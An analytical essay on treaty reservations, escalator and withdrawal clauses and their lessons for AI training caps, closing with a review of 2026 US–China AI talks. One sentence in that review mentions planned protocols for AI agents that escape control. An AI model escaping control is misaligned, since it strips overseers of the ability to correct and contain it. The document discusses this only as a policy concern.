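All but two of the 23, Israel and North Korea, belong to the chemical treaty. For the other 21, the reservation has no present use, since the chemical treaty forbids what the reservation allows. It would matter again if one of them left that treaty, because the state would still be bound by the Protocol but would keep its right to retaliate, except where customary law forbids it. Withdrawing the reservation now would make leaving the chemical treaty less attractive. Perhaps that is why some governments have not withdrawn theirs,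 though neglect is the more likely explanation for Fiji or the Solomon Islands.

The UN General Assembly repeats its call for states to withdraw their reservations every two years, most recently on 2 December 2024. A committee had earlier approved the text by 177 votes to none, with Israel and the United States abstaining, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Israel still has the freedom that its reservation protects, but the United States abstained even though it had renounced the right in 1991 and given it up by treaty in 1997.

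### Does the rule keep the hard cases out?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids reservations, has more parties than the Geneva Protocol, which states could join with reservations. The Convention had 193 parties in November 2026, as TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reports, against about 148 for the Protocol. These totals do not support the prediction that a treaty without reservations will attract safe countries and lose dangerous ones because states join only when they can protect themselves against outsiders and cheats.

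But the totals are a weak test, because most of those 193 states never wanted chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The first three belong to the Geneva Protocol, so the weaker treaty binds three difficult states that the stronger one does not. Egypt has long refused to join the convention until Israel joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is in effect a participation condition, though it concerns a different weapon. A ban on reservations stops a government from attaching such a condition when it joins, but the government can still apply the condition by not joining.

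Pressure probably mattered more than the treaty's text for the holdouts that eventually joined. Libya joined as part of a settlement that ended its isolation, Iraq after an invasion had removed its government, and Syria under threat of American air strikes after the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013.

The mine ban better supports the objection. At the final negotiations in Oslo in 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long transition period, among other changes. The other states refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, but it is hard to imagine a reservation that would have persuaded one to join without defeating the treaty's purpose. The no-reservations rule does the most harm when a powerful state objects to one part of a ban but could accept the rest.

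Syria is the worst case of a state that joined and cheated. It declared 27 production facilities, all of which inspectors verified as destroyed, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces then kept using chlorine, and used sarin in 2017. The United Nations reported that in 2023 the OPCW's staff still could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities cooperated, and in May 2026 inspectors confirmed a find of hidden munitions. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), these were 42 aerial bombs, which Syria destroyed that August.

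A right to retaliate would not have helped the victims, who were Syrian civilians and rebels without gas. The Protocol did not clearly apply to civil wars, but the chemical treaty did. The other parties' response was slow and partial. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's vote in the OPCW. Syria has since recovered its rights, and its delegation now wants a timetable for ending the remaining special measures, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. The treaty did not stop the attacks, but it removed most of Assad's arsenal, which he could have used to make them much larger.

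Russia is a harder test, because nobody can disarm it by threatening air strikes. In its November 2026 statement, Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops and of poisoning opponents with nerve agents. Russia denies this. With a compliance condition, Ukraine could have declared itself released from the chemical treaty and sought chemical weapons of its own. Instead, as a party to the treaty, it investigated the attacks and published a report. The OPCW's staff found the report's methods sound, and Britain wants the OPCW to identify those responsible. If the OPCW names Russia, the parties can limit Russia's rights in the organisation and refer the matter to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

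## Leaving, suspending or raising limits when a rival is not bound

Governments that cannot attach conditions when they join a treaty can still respond later to what their rivals do. Article XVI of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Other treaties have let parties raise their own limits when a country outside the treaty built beyond those limits. Russia and Ukraine have each claimed a right to suspend a treaty that does not mention suspension.

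| Device | Trigger | Notice | Size of the release | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French reservation to the Geneva Protocol | An enemy is outside the treaty, or it or its ally uses gas | None | The gas ban, towards that enemy | An outsider can join; no rule after a violation |
| Escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty | An outsider orders, builds or buys a ship over the limits | Three months, with talks | As much as the party thinks its security requires | The parties can agree on a new limit |
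| Supreme-interests clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Extraordinary events, as the party judges them | Three months | The whole treaty, towards everyone | Joining again |
| Withdrawal from the 1997 mine ban | Any reason, explained in full | Six months, longer in war | The whole treaty, towards everyone | Joining again |
| Claimed suspension | Whatever the suspending state alleges | None | Whatever that state chooses | It resumes when it likes |

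### Destroyers and battleships

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not join that part of it. Article 21 therefore contained an escalator clause. A party could raise its tonnage if it judged that warship building by a country outside the limits materially affected its own security. It first had to tell the other two parties how much it would add and why, and they could then raise theirs in proportion.

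Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. It had first sought agreement, but the United States and Japan were disinclined to discuss the idea, according to a question in Parliament that June (Hansard, 1936). Britain gave notice anyway on 15 July. The United States replied "very reluctantly" that it would do the same, according to *Competitive Naval Policies* (New Zealand Herald, 1936). Japan answered that it would keep about 11,000 tons of extra destroyers and 15,600 tons of extra submarines (*Old Naval Vessels*, Papers Past newspaper archive), although Britain had not asked for more submarines.

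In December Britain invoked Article 21 again to keep five old cruisers. Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister for the navy, said in Hansard (1936) that no power would want to scrap serviceable ships while the international situation was getting worse. This was a much looser reason than the clause allowed, since it required new shipbuilding by a power not bound by the limits, but the United States did not object. Britain also accepted limits on the ships. Papers Past's *Britain to Retain Five Cruisers* reports that they would serve for at most five more years in peacetime, as anti-aircraft ships with lighter guns. The episode is a mild test of the clause, because the ships were old and the 1930 limits were due to expire that month.

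By then Japan had rejected naval limits altogether. It had given notice in 1934 to end the Washington naval treaty of 1922, and it walked out of the next London conference in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* without it that March. The treaty capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937.

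The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington Treaty had not agreed to it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose for all parties. Britain had already laid down two battleships with 14-inch guns in January 1937, while the United States waited and gave its new ships 16-inch guns. Britain's early restraint left it with smaller guns on those ships, though the fallback kept a ceiling in place.

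The 1936 treaty let parties depart from their obligations in three other ways. Under Article 6, a party alarmed by another country's cruisers could build larger ones, and every other party could then do the same. Article 24 let a party at war suspend any of its obligations by notifying the others. Under Article 25, a party could exceed the limits if a non-party had built battleships, aircraft carriers or submarines beyond them. It had to state how far it would go and why, and then consult the others for three months about keeping the increase small.

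Reports reached Washington and London that Japan was building battleships far above 35,000 tons. The treaty powers asked Japan about its plans, and on 12 February 1938 it refused to disclose them. In its reply, reprinted in *Events Leading Up to World War II*, Japan complained that other countries had rejected its reasonable wishes on disarmament and that no fair treaty yet bound it.

The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, wanted to use the escalator clause, but he admitted in a telegram of 8 March, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (Hull, 1938), that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that a country outside the treaty had authorised or built an oversized ship. He argued that Japan's secrecy itself affected American security. A marginal note reading "OK F.D.R." shows that President Roosevelt approved this position. Later that month,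 in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed that the parties justify the step by saying that Japan's refusal left them no choice but to accept the reports. He also wanted no upper limit on the size of ships or their guns.

He did not get that. Britain and the United States gave notice around the end of March, and after talks they and France signed a protocol on 30 June. Duff Cooper, by then Britain's navy minister, told Parliament that the new limit was 45,000 tons, with guns still at 16 inches (Hansard, 1938). Britain had wanted a lower figure, but this was the lowest the governments could agree on. Britain said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain the same day, and the Soviet Union did so in July, as the Timaru Herald's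 *Naval Policy* (1938) reported. Italy, which had not signed in 1936, accepted the higher limit in December.

The suspicions about Japan were correct. It had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons, so even the new limit was far too low to match it. Still, the clause did what its drafters intended, since no party left over Japan's building and the United States accepted a ceiling it had said it did not want. The drawback was that the limit rose by 10,000 tons for navies that had no quarrel with one another. The rise also gave Japan an excuse for building bigger ships. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Japanese naval circles responded in April that Japan would have to do so if the others did, though it was already building the *Yamato*.

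### Leaving for supreme interests

Most nuclear treaties offer no way to raise a limit, but they let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", in the NPT's wording (quoted in Joyner 2012). The events must relate to the subject matter of the treaty. The party must give notice and state its reasons, but it decides for itself whether the events qualify.

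The clause does not require a breach, or even any act by another party. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush justified it by the danger of missile attacks from terrorists and "rogue" states (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The withdrawal ended the treaty, so Russia, the only other party, lost its protection because of countries that had never belonged to it. China played a smaller part in the American exit from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The legal ground was a Russian missile that broke the treaty, but President Trump also complained that China was free to build weapons that the treaty denied to the United States.

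North Korea is the only state to have used the NPT's withdrawal clause. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after inspectors had caught it hiding plutonium work, and suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect. As Ford recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, it completed the withdrawal in January 2003, after American officials had confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea claimed it needed only one more day's notice, because it had served the rest in 1993. Many governments do not accept that it left lawfully. Its case shows that a clause meant to protect a threatened state can also help one that has been cheating, because the cheating state chooses when the notice period starts.

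### Five exits from the mine ban

The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines has a looser rule. Under Article 20 a party may withdraw for any reason if it explains the reason in full to the other parties and the UN Security Council. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is then in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

Five neighbours of Russia used this rule in 2025. In March, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, arguing that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armies needed more freedom in choosing weapons. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave, citing the long-term danger from Russia and the war in Ukraine, where minefields had slowed attacks. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland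 on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

All five governments knew that Russia had always been outside the treaty when they joined between 2003 and 2012, so its absence alone cannot explain these decisions. Russia's freedom to use mines began to matter to them after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made them think they were more likely to need mines themselves. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, arguing that departures would weaken the stigma against mines everywhere.

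A participation condition would not have helped the five states, because the treaty bans possessing mines, whoever they are meant for. Finland, which had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015, had to either keep the whole treaty or leave it. Leaving released Finland from the ban in relation to Sweden and Norway as fully as in relation to Russia.

The rule about war exists because an army wants forbidden weapons most when it is fighting. It stops a government from dropping the ban during a war, but it also gives a government that fears an attack a reason to leave early, as the five did while at peace.

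Ukraine could not leave the convention during its war with Russia, because a notice of withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended. President Zelensky approved a decision to withdraw in June 2025, more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion began. In July Ukraine therefore told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention. It argued that it could not have foreseen such a war when it ratified in the 2000s.

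Several other parties objected, and their legal case is strong. The convention bans mines "under any circumstances", contains no right to suspend, and deals expressly with a party that wants to leave during a war. Ukraine cannot rely on material breach either, since Russia is not a party. Its remaining argument is Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Under the text that Finke reproduces, the parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. The war has made Ukraine's obligation far more burdensome but has not changed its extent.

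Ukraine has the stronger argument about fairness. Poland and Finland, at peace and inside NATO, could leave in six months, while Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, could not leave at all. That is a good reason to think the drafters struck the wrong balance in Article 20, but it doesn't give a party the right to change the article on its own. If Ukraine's claim succeeded, any party at war could make the same one.

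### Russia's suspension and its mirror

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Either country could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, but the treaty had no rule on suspension. President Putin nevertheless announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending it, alleging that the United States had not complied. Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

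The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Over the following months it withheld its own data and notifications, which it called a countermeasure that it would reverse if Russia complied again. Each side had set aside only part of the treaty and left open a return to full compliance. But they had kept the numerical limits without the inspections, so each had to estimate the other's warheads from satellites and other intelligence.

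Neither government resumed full implementation of New START. The treaty allowed only one five-year extension, which the parties had already used. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries reached no agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Suspension probably did preserve the limits for three years, since full withdrawal in 2023 would have ended them that May, but it did not bring the two sides any closer to replacing them.

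Russia's step on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was a purer case of matching. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States signed it, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000, but in November 2023 Putin signed a law withdrawing that ratification, which he presented as mirroring the American position. Both countries remain signatories.

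Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023 had little legal effect. The treaty was not in force, so Russia gave up no rights against others and escaped few duties. Politically it was a step backwards, because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, and Russia became the ninth whose ratification is missing. Russia said it would not test unless the United States did. In October 2025 President Trump ordered American testing on an equal footing with other countries, and within days Putin asked his officials to study preparations for Russian tests. It was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, which matters because a state that promises only to copy its rival has to interpret the rival correctly.

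### Do measured steps keep states in?

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the American legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares exit and escape clauses to insurance. More governments join an agreement, and they accept deeper commitments, if they can limit their losses when it turns out badly. Some of the researchers he reviews argue that a treaty which lets parties suspend a duty, if they accept some loss in return, will survive pressure that would end a stricter treaty.

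The naval treaties fit this idea. Japan's secret battleship was a more direct threat to the American and British navies than Russia's mines were to Finland, yet the naval powers agreed on a higher limit and stayed in their treaty, while Finland left the mine ban. A tonnage limit can rise from 35,000 to 45,000 and still be a limit, but a ban on mines has no middle position unless its drafters create one, for example by letting a threatened party store mines without laying them. That might have kept Finland in the treaty. However, other parties with dangerous neighbours would have asked for the same permission, and the ban on possession is what makes it hard for an army to lay mines quickly.

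Critics argue that states use an easy release for convenience. Helfer grants that a government may leave, or threaten to, whenever a treaty becomes burdensome, and that partners who expect this will put less effort into complying. The escalator clauses support this concern. Britain interpreted the trigger loosely in December 1936, and the United States invoked the clause in 1938 without convincing proof. Each use also entitled other parties to increases they had not needed.

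Helfer gives similar evidence from trade law. Members of the world trade agreement invoked its clause on emergency import barriers 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They were supposed to compensate the countries they harmed or accept retaliation, but compensation and retaliation both became rare. This evidence is of limited use for arms control because tariffs are easy to reverse, while a battleship takes years to build.

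The best-known study of exit clauses, Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), used a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports that 60 per cent of them had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. Treaties that had to deal with a temptation to cheat tended to require longer notice of withdrawal. Negotiators apparently believe that a quick exit helps cheats, which fits the North Korean case. The finding is about how governments write treaties and does not show that longer notice makes them stay.

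Most governments that can leave a treaty do not, which gives some support to the case for exit clauses. Helfer found 1,546 withdrawals across 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and only 191 of those treaties lost any party. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a study of treaties registered with the United Nations, finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones, and that departures peak at times of global upheaval. The five withdrawals from the mine-ban treaty fit that last pattern. The low rate for security treaties could mean that governments value them more, or only that many of them have no exit clause.

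Leaving a treaty also does harm that a partial release may avoid. The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that after a state quits a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. He attributes this to their own experience of being let down, which would explain why outsiders react less. The American and British notices of 1938 caused no such harm, because the other parties had agreed to the procedure in advance and helped set the new limit. Other parties also know about a French-style reservation from the start, but it releases a state without any talks. In 1938, three months of consultation led the United States, which had demanded no limit, to accept one of 45,000 tons.

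## AI obligations that wait for the United States and China to join

Escalator and withdrawal clauses help a state that has made a promise and then finds that a rival has not. No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state or company may build, so governments can still decide at the outset whether such a limit should take effect only once the United States and China join. The delegates of 1925 worried about one absent power, Soviet Russia, while negotiators of an AI treaty would have to worry about two, neither of which has offered to limit its own AI development.

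### Which AI promises a state can split

Most rules on the use of AI could bind a country only toward other countries that have joined the treaty, as the gas ban did. A commander can require an officer to approve every strike on one enemy and let drones pick their own targets against another. Limits on training could not work this way, because a company either has a more capable model or doesn't, whoever the opponent is. A training limit is therefore closer to the bans on possessing germ and chemical weapons.

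| Promise | Can a state split it between countries? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No strikes without human approval | Yes | Troops of several countries may share a battlefield |
| No AI attacks on power grids or hospitals | Yes | Malicious code can spread beyond its target |
| Human control of nuclear launch | In law, hardly in practice | One command system serves against every enemy |
| Sharing test results, warnings and chips | Yes | Outsiders may get them through a party |
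| Testing models before release | By market only | The same model may be on sale in many countries |
| Limits on training compute | No | The model exists for use against everyone, or not at all |
| Limits on research | No | Results are hard to keep inside one country |

Cyberattacks on infrastructure can spread beyond their targets, which is the problem General Sosnkowski saw with germs. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain blamed on Russia, hit Ukraine first and then disabled companies around the world. If a treaty let a state attack outsiders' networks but not those of other parties, the state could easily break its promise by accident.

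Nuclear launch is a different case, because a state has its own reasons to keep a human in control. An automatic system that responded to a false alarm could start a war that destroys the state that built it, whether or not its enemy had signed a treaty. A state would want such a system out of fear that a surprise attack would kill the leaders who have to give the launch order. A rival's promise to keep a human in control does little to remove that fear, so a participation condition adds little here.

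Sharing is the easiest duty to limit to certain states. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention already trade the most dangerous chemicals only with one another, and AI powers could likewise share advanced chips or early warnings only with one another.

### Four ways to wait for a rival

Suppose seven states negotiate a cap on the compute used to train AI models. Leader has the most capable models, and Rival is six months behind. The other five are smaller states, and one of them, Challenger, could reach the current frontier in about two years.

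*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It estimates that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival.

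The simplest design is a joint start, in which the treaty enters into force only when the United States and China have both ratified it. Neither risks being bound without the other, but either can prevent the treaty from binding any of the seven states. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty, so a minority in one legislature could leave six other countries without a cap. China can also ask for concessions in return for joining, and both countries can continue training AI models while they bargain.

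The Washington gas treaty of 1922 never took effect because France refused to ratify it, and the nuclear test ban of 1996 cannot take effect until nine more named states ratify it. Meanwhile, governments have built most of the test ban's worldwide monitoring network, which has detected every North Korean nuclear test. States could similarly build ways of counting chips before a cap on AI training took effect.

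A members-only treaty works like the Geneva Protocol. If Leader and the smaller states promise one another not to attack hospitals with AI, Rival can't block the treaty by staying out, and the treaty doesn't protect Rival.

Limiting the duty to members achieves nothing for the training cap. Leader must either keep the cap in full, which Rival can exploit, or stay out, and it would probably stay out. Rival would then have something close to a veto in practice, though not in law, because a cap among five smaller states restrains nobody near the frontier. If the drafters instead released Leader from the cap while Rival was outside, they would have to release the smaller states too or treat Leader differently from them. Releasing everyone would recreate the Hague clause of 1899.

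A treaty can treat Leader differently by giving it a dormant duty. The treaty enters into force for the smaller states, and Leader ratifies it too, but Leader's cap starts only when Rival ratifies. Rival can therefore block Leader's cap, but not any other state's obligations. Meanwhile, Leader can accept the parts that burden it little, such as reporting serious incidents.

The wording of the trigger can determine whether the caps ever start. If Leader's cap starts when Rival "is bound", and Rival's cap starts when Leader "is bound", neither will start. If each cap starts when the other state deposits its ratification, both start on the same day.

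The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America had a similar structure. It was to take full effect only after every state in the region had joined and the nuclear powers had accepted its protocols, but a state could waive those requirements and be bound immediately. Mexico and most of its neighbours did so. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver, so the treaty did not bind them, and Argentina, Brazil's main rival, had signed but not ratified. All three brought the treaty into force for themselves in 1994, eight years before Cuba became the last state in the region to ratify. For the quarter of a century before 1994, the treaty bound the states that had waived the requirements, but not Brazil and Argentina, which had the region's most advanced nuclear industries.

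Smaller states may resent a dormant duty because they would accept a limit while the strongest power stayed free. States without a chemical industry opposed an export ban in 1925 for the same reason. Most of the five would lose little, since they train no large models, but Challenger would give up its chance of catching up and might reasonably ask for a dormant duty of its own.

Leader can also go first for a limited time under a deadline design, in which its cap starts at once and lapses on a set date if Rival has not joined. Rival cannot prevent the cap from starting, but it can end Leader's restraint by waiting. If Rival's pace does not change and Leader works at a fraction *s* of its old pace for *t* months, Leader loses (1 − *s*) × *t* months of its lead. Leader would lose half of a six-month lead by stopping completely for three months or working at half speed for six, and all of it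 by stopping completely for six.

The real loss could be smaller, because Rival may have been learning from Leader's products, and Leader can keep buying chips during the pause. It could be larger if researchers leave for Rival's companies.

The Soviet Union tried something like this with nuclear tests. In August 1985 it stopped testing until the end of the year and offered to continue the halt if the United States joined. It extended the halt several times while the Americans went on testing, then resumed its own tests in February 1987. In October 1991 it announced another halt, for one year, and the US Congress imposed an American one in 1992. The end of the Cold War probably explains the different American response better than anything in the two offers. Repeated extensions can also weaken an offer, because once Rival believes that Leader will always extend the deadline, the deadline no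 longer gives it a reason to join.

| Design | Before Rival joins | Who can block what |
|---|---|---|
| Joint start | Nobody is bound | Leader and Rival can each block the cap for all seven |
| Members only | Whoever has joined is bound | Nobody can block the treaty, but Leader has little reason to join |
| Dormant duty | The smaller states are bound, Leader is not | Rival can block Leader's cap |
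| Deadline | Leader and the smaller states are bound | Rival can end Leader's cap by waiting |

If Leader's only fear is stopping alone, a dormant duty protects it as well as a joint start does and leaves Rival with less power over everyone else. The one advantage of a joint start is that Leader and Rival enter as equals. That may matter to a government that would never sign a treaty designed around its refusal to join.

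### Two proposals and their members

MIRI's proposal would have the United States and China lead a coalition as the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement. Other states with power over AI development could be added later. Scher and colleagues want few states to decide on changes so that the rules can adapt quickly. Smaller states would therefore accept limits that the United States and China could change.

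The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure training compute, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. By the paper's figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times.

Under the proposal, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The proposal can't be limited to two countries, because a very large number of companies and universities could afford that many chips.

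France's reservation left it free to act as it chose towards states outside the treaty, whereas the coalition MIRI proposes would try to stop outsiders from developing dangerous AI. The coalition would first offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would then turn to export controls on chips, economic sanctions and visa bans, and would "disrupt" dangerous development if needed. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow the United States and China.

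That expectation is the weakest part of the plan. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so the coalition would need another legal ground for using force, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution authorizing it. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how the coalition would disrupt a programme in Russia. But advanced chips come from very few suppliers, which gives the coalition a means of pressure that nuclear negotiators never had.

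Some of those suppliers are in small countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that chip factories need. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement in November 2026 in favour of international rules on military AI. The Dutch minister also rejected an American bill to tighten limits on exporting chip-making equipment to China, and insisted that export controls were his own country's decision. A smaller state can therefore block part of the plan in practice, even if the treaty gives it no veto.

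Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, that verification could leak secrets, and that the political will does not exist. Their six-month estimate, made in 2025, covers only how soon a Chinese company would reach the American frontier. They say it is unclear how far that frontier is from the superhuman systems they fear.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that is "conditional" in a different sense: a pause in development would depend on what auditors find in a model, not on whether rival states have joined. The treaty would set a compute threshold above which a developer needs rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could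 pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

A risk trigger does not settle who has to join before the treaty starts, and any of the four designs could supply that rule. But a risk condition can conflict with a participation condition. Suppose auditors find that Leader's newest model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and Rival is outside the treaty. The risk condition would require Leader to stop, while a participation condition would let it continue. The case for stopping is that the model is dangerous to Leader's own population whatever Rival does.

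The objection is that the auditors may be wrong. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report that the researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still not help someone make a weapon. Leader could lose months to a false alarm while Rival kept going.

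The review also shows how much the threshold affects who has to join. The proposals it collected set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, while President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports only above 10^26. At the top of that range, a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do nearly all the training that matters, so a condition naming those two states makes sense. At the bottom, developers in dozens of countries could cross the threshold, and the participation of two governments would cover much less of the relevant training. Several proposals also call for regular reviews of the threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and the number of states concerned could grow well beyond two.

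### What Washington and Beijing have agreed in 2026

The two governments have talked about AI more in 2026 than could have been expected when the proposals were written, but the talks have been about warnings and military use. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. According to the Hong Kong report *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, from Now Finance, Bessent hoped for shared protocols on AI agents that escape control and on non-state hackers. He left any slowdown to the companies, saying they could slow their work whenever they liked.

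Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the talks on 24 September and said they were part of the existing trade negotiations. This ties the AI talks to tariffs. Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) reports that the trade truce expires in January, and the United States was reportedly planning new tariffs in late November. If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue could lose its forum.

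Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and Beijing made no immediate comment (ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)). On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue, but that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Washington has shown no interest in giving the UN that role.

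Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). After meeting Xi again in November, he sounded more open, telling Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also told journalists that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, short for super intelligence. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports both remarks.

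If Trump means that last remark, none of the four designs would satisfy him. A participation condition addresses a country's fear that it will stop while its rival continues. It offers nothing to a government that wants to win, because a treaty that stopped both countries would also keep the leading country from winning.

The November 19 meeting in Shenzhen produced the year's only understanding on what AI may do. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second rule is narrower than the first because it does not bar AI from acting alone in minor military actions.

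VOA reports that neither rule appeared in a written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. The American government has not said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question the Czech article also raises. The clearest precedent is the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

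The United States and China chose to address the military use of AI, which supports the distinction between use and training. A government can promise to keep officers in charge of strikes and still build the best models it can. Bessent told CNBC that the military rule had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI. If the understanding became a treaty between the two countries, each would owe the duty only to the other. Other countries would have no protection under it, like non-parties to the Geneva Protocol in 1925.

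Little public information is available about the dialogue due by November. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the next session. No public account of that session seems to have appeared by 4 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

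The United States has tightened its controls on chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced computing power in other countries. China's foreign ministry responded on 4 December by warning against a "technological iron curtain" (News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026)). A state that joins a training cap would expect its rival to stop trying to weaken that state by other means, so each new control probably makes China less willing to accept a joint cap.

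### The case for waiting and the case for acting first

The best argument for waiting is that a training cap on one country moves the frontier somewhere else. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up after six months, and the United States would then have less to offer in a negotiation. Bessent adds a military reason, saying that Chinese models are behind AI-based attacks and that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence. He is defending his own government's policy, but any leading state needs strong systems to find weaknesses in its own networks before others do.

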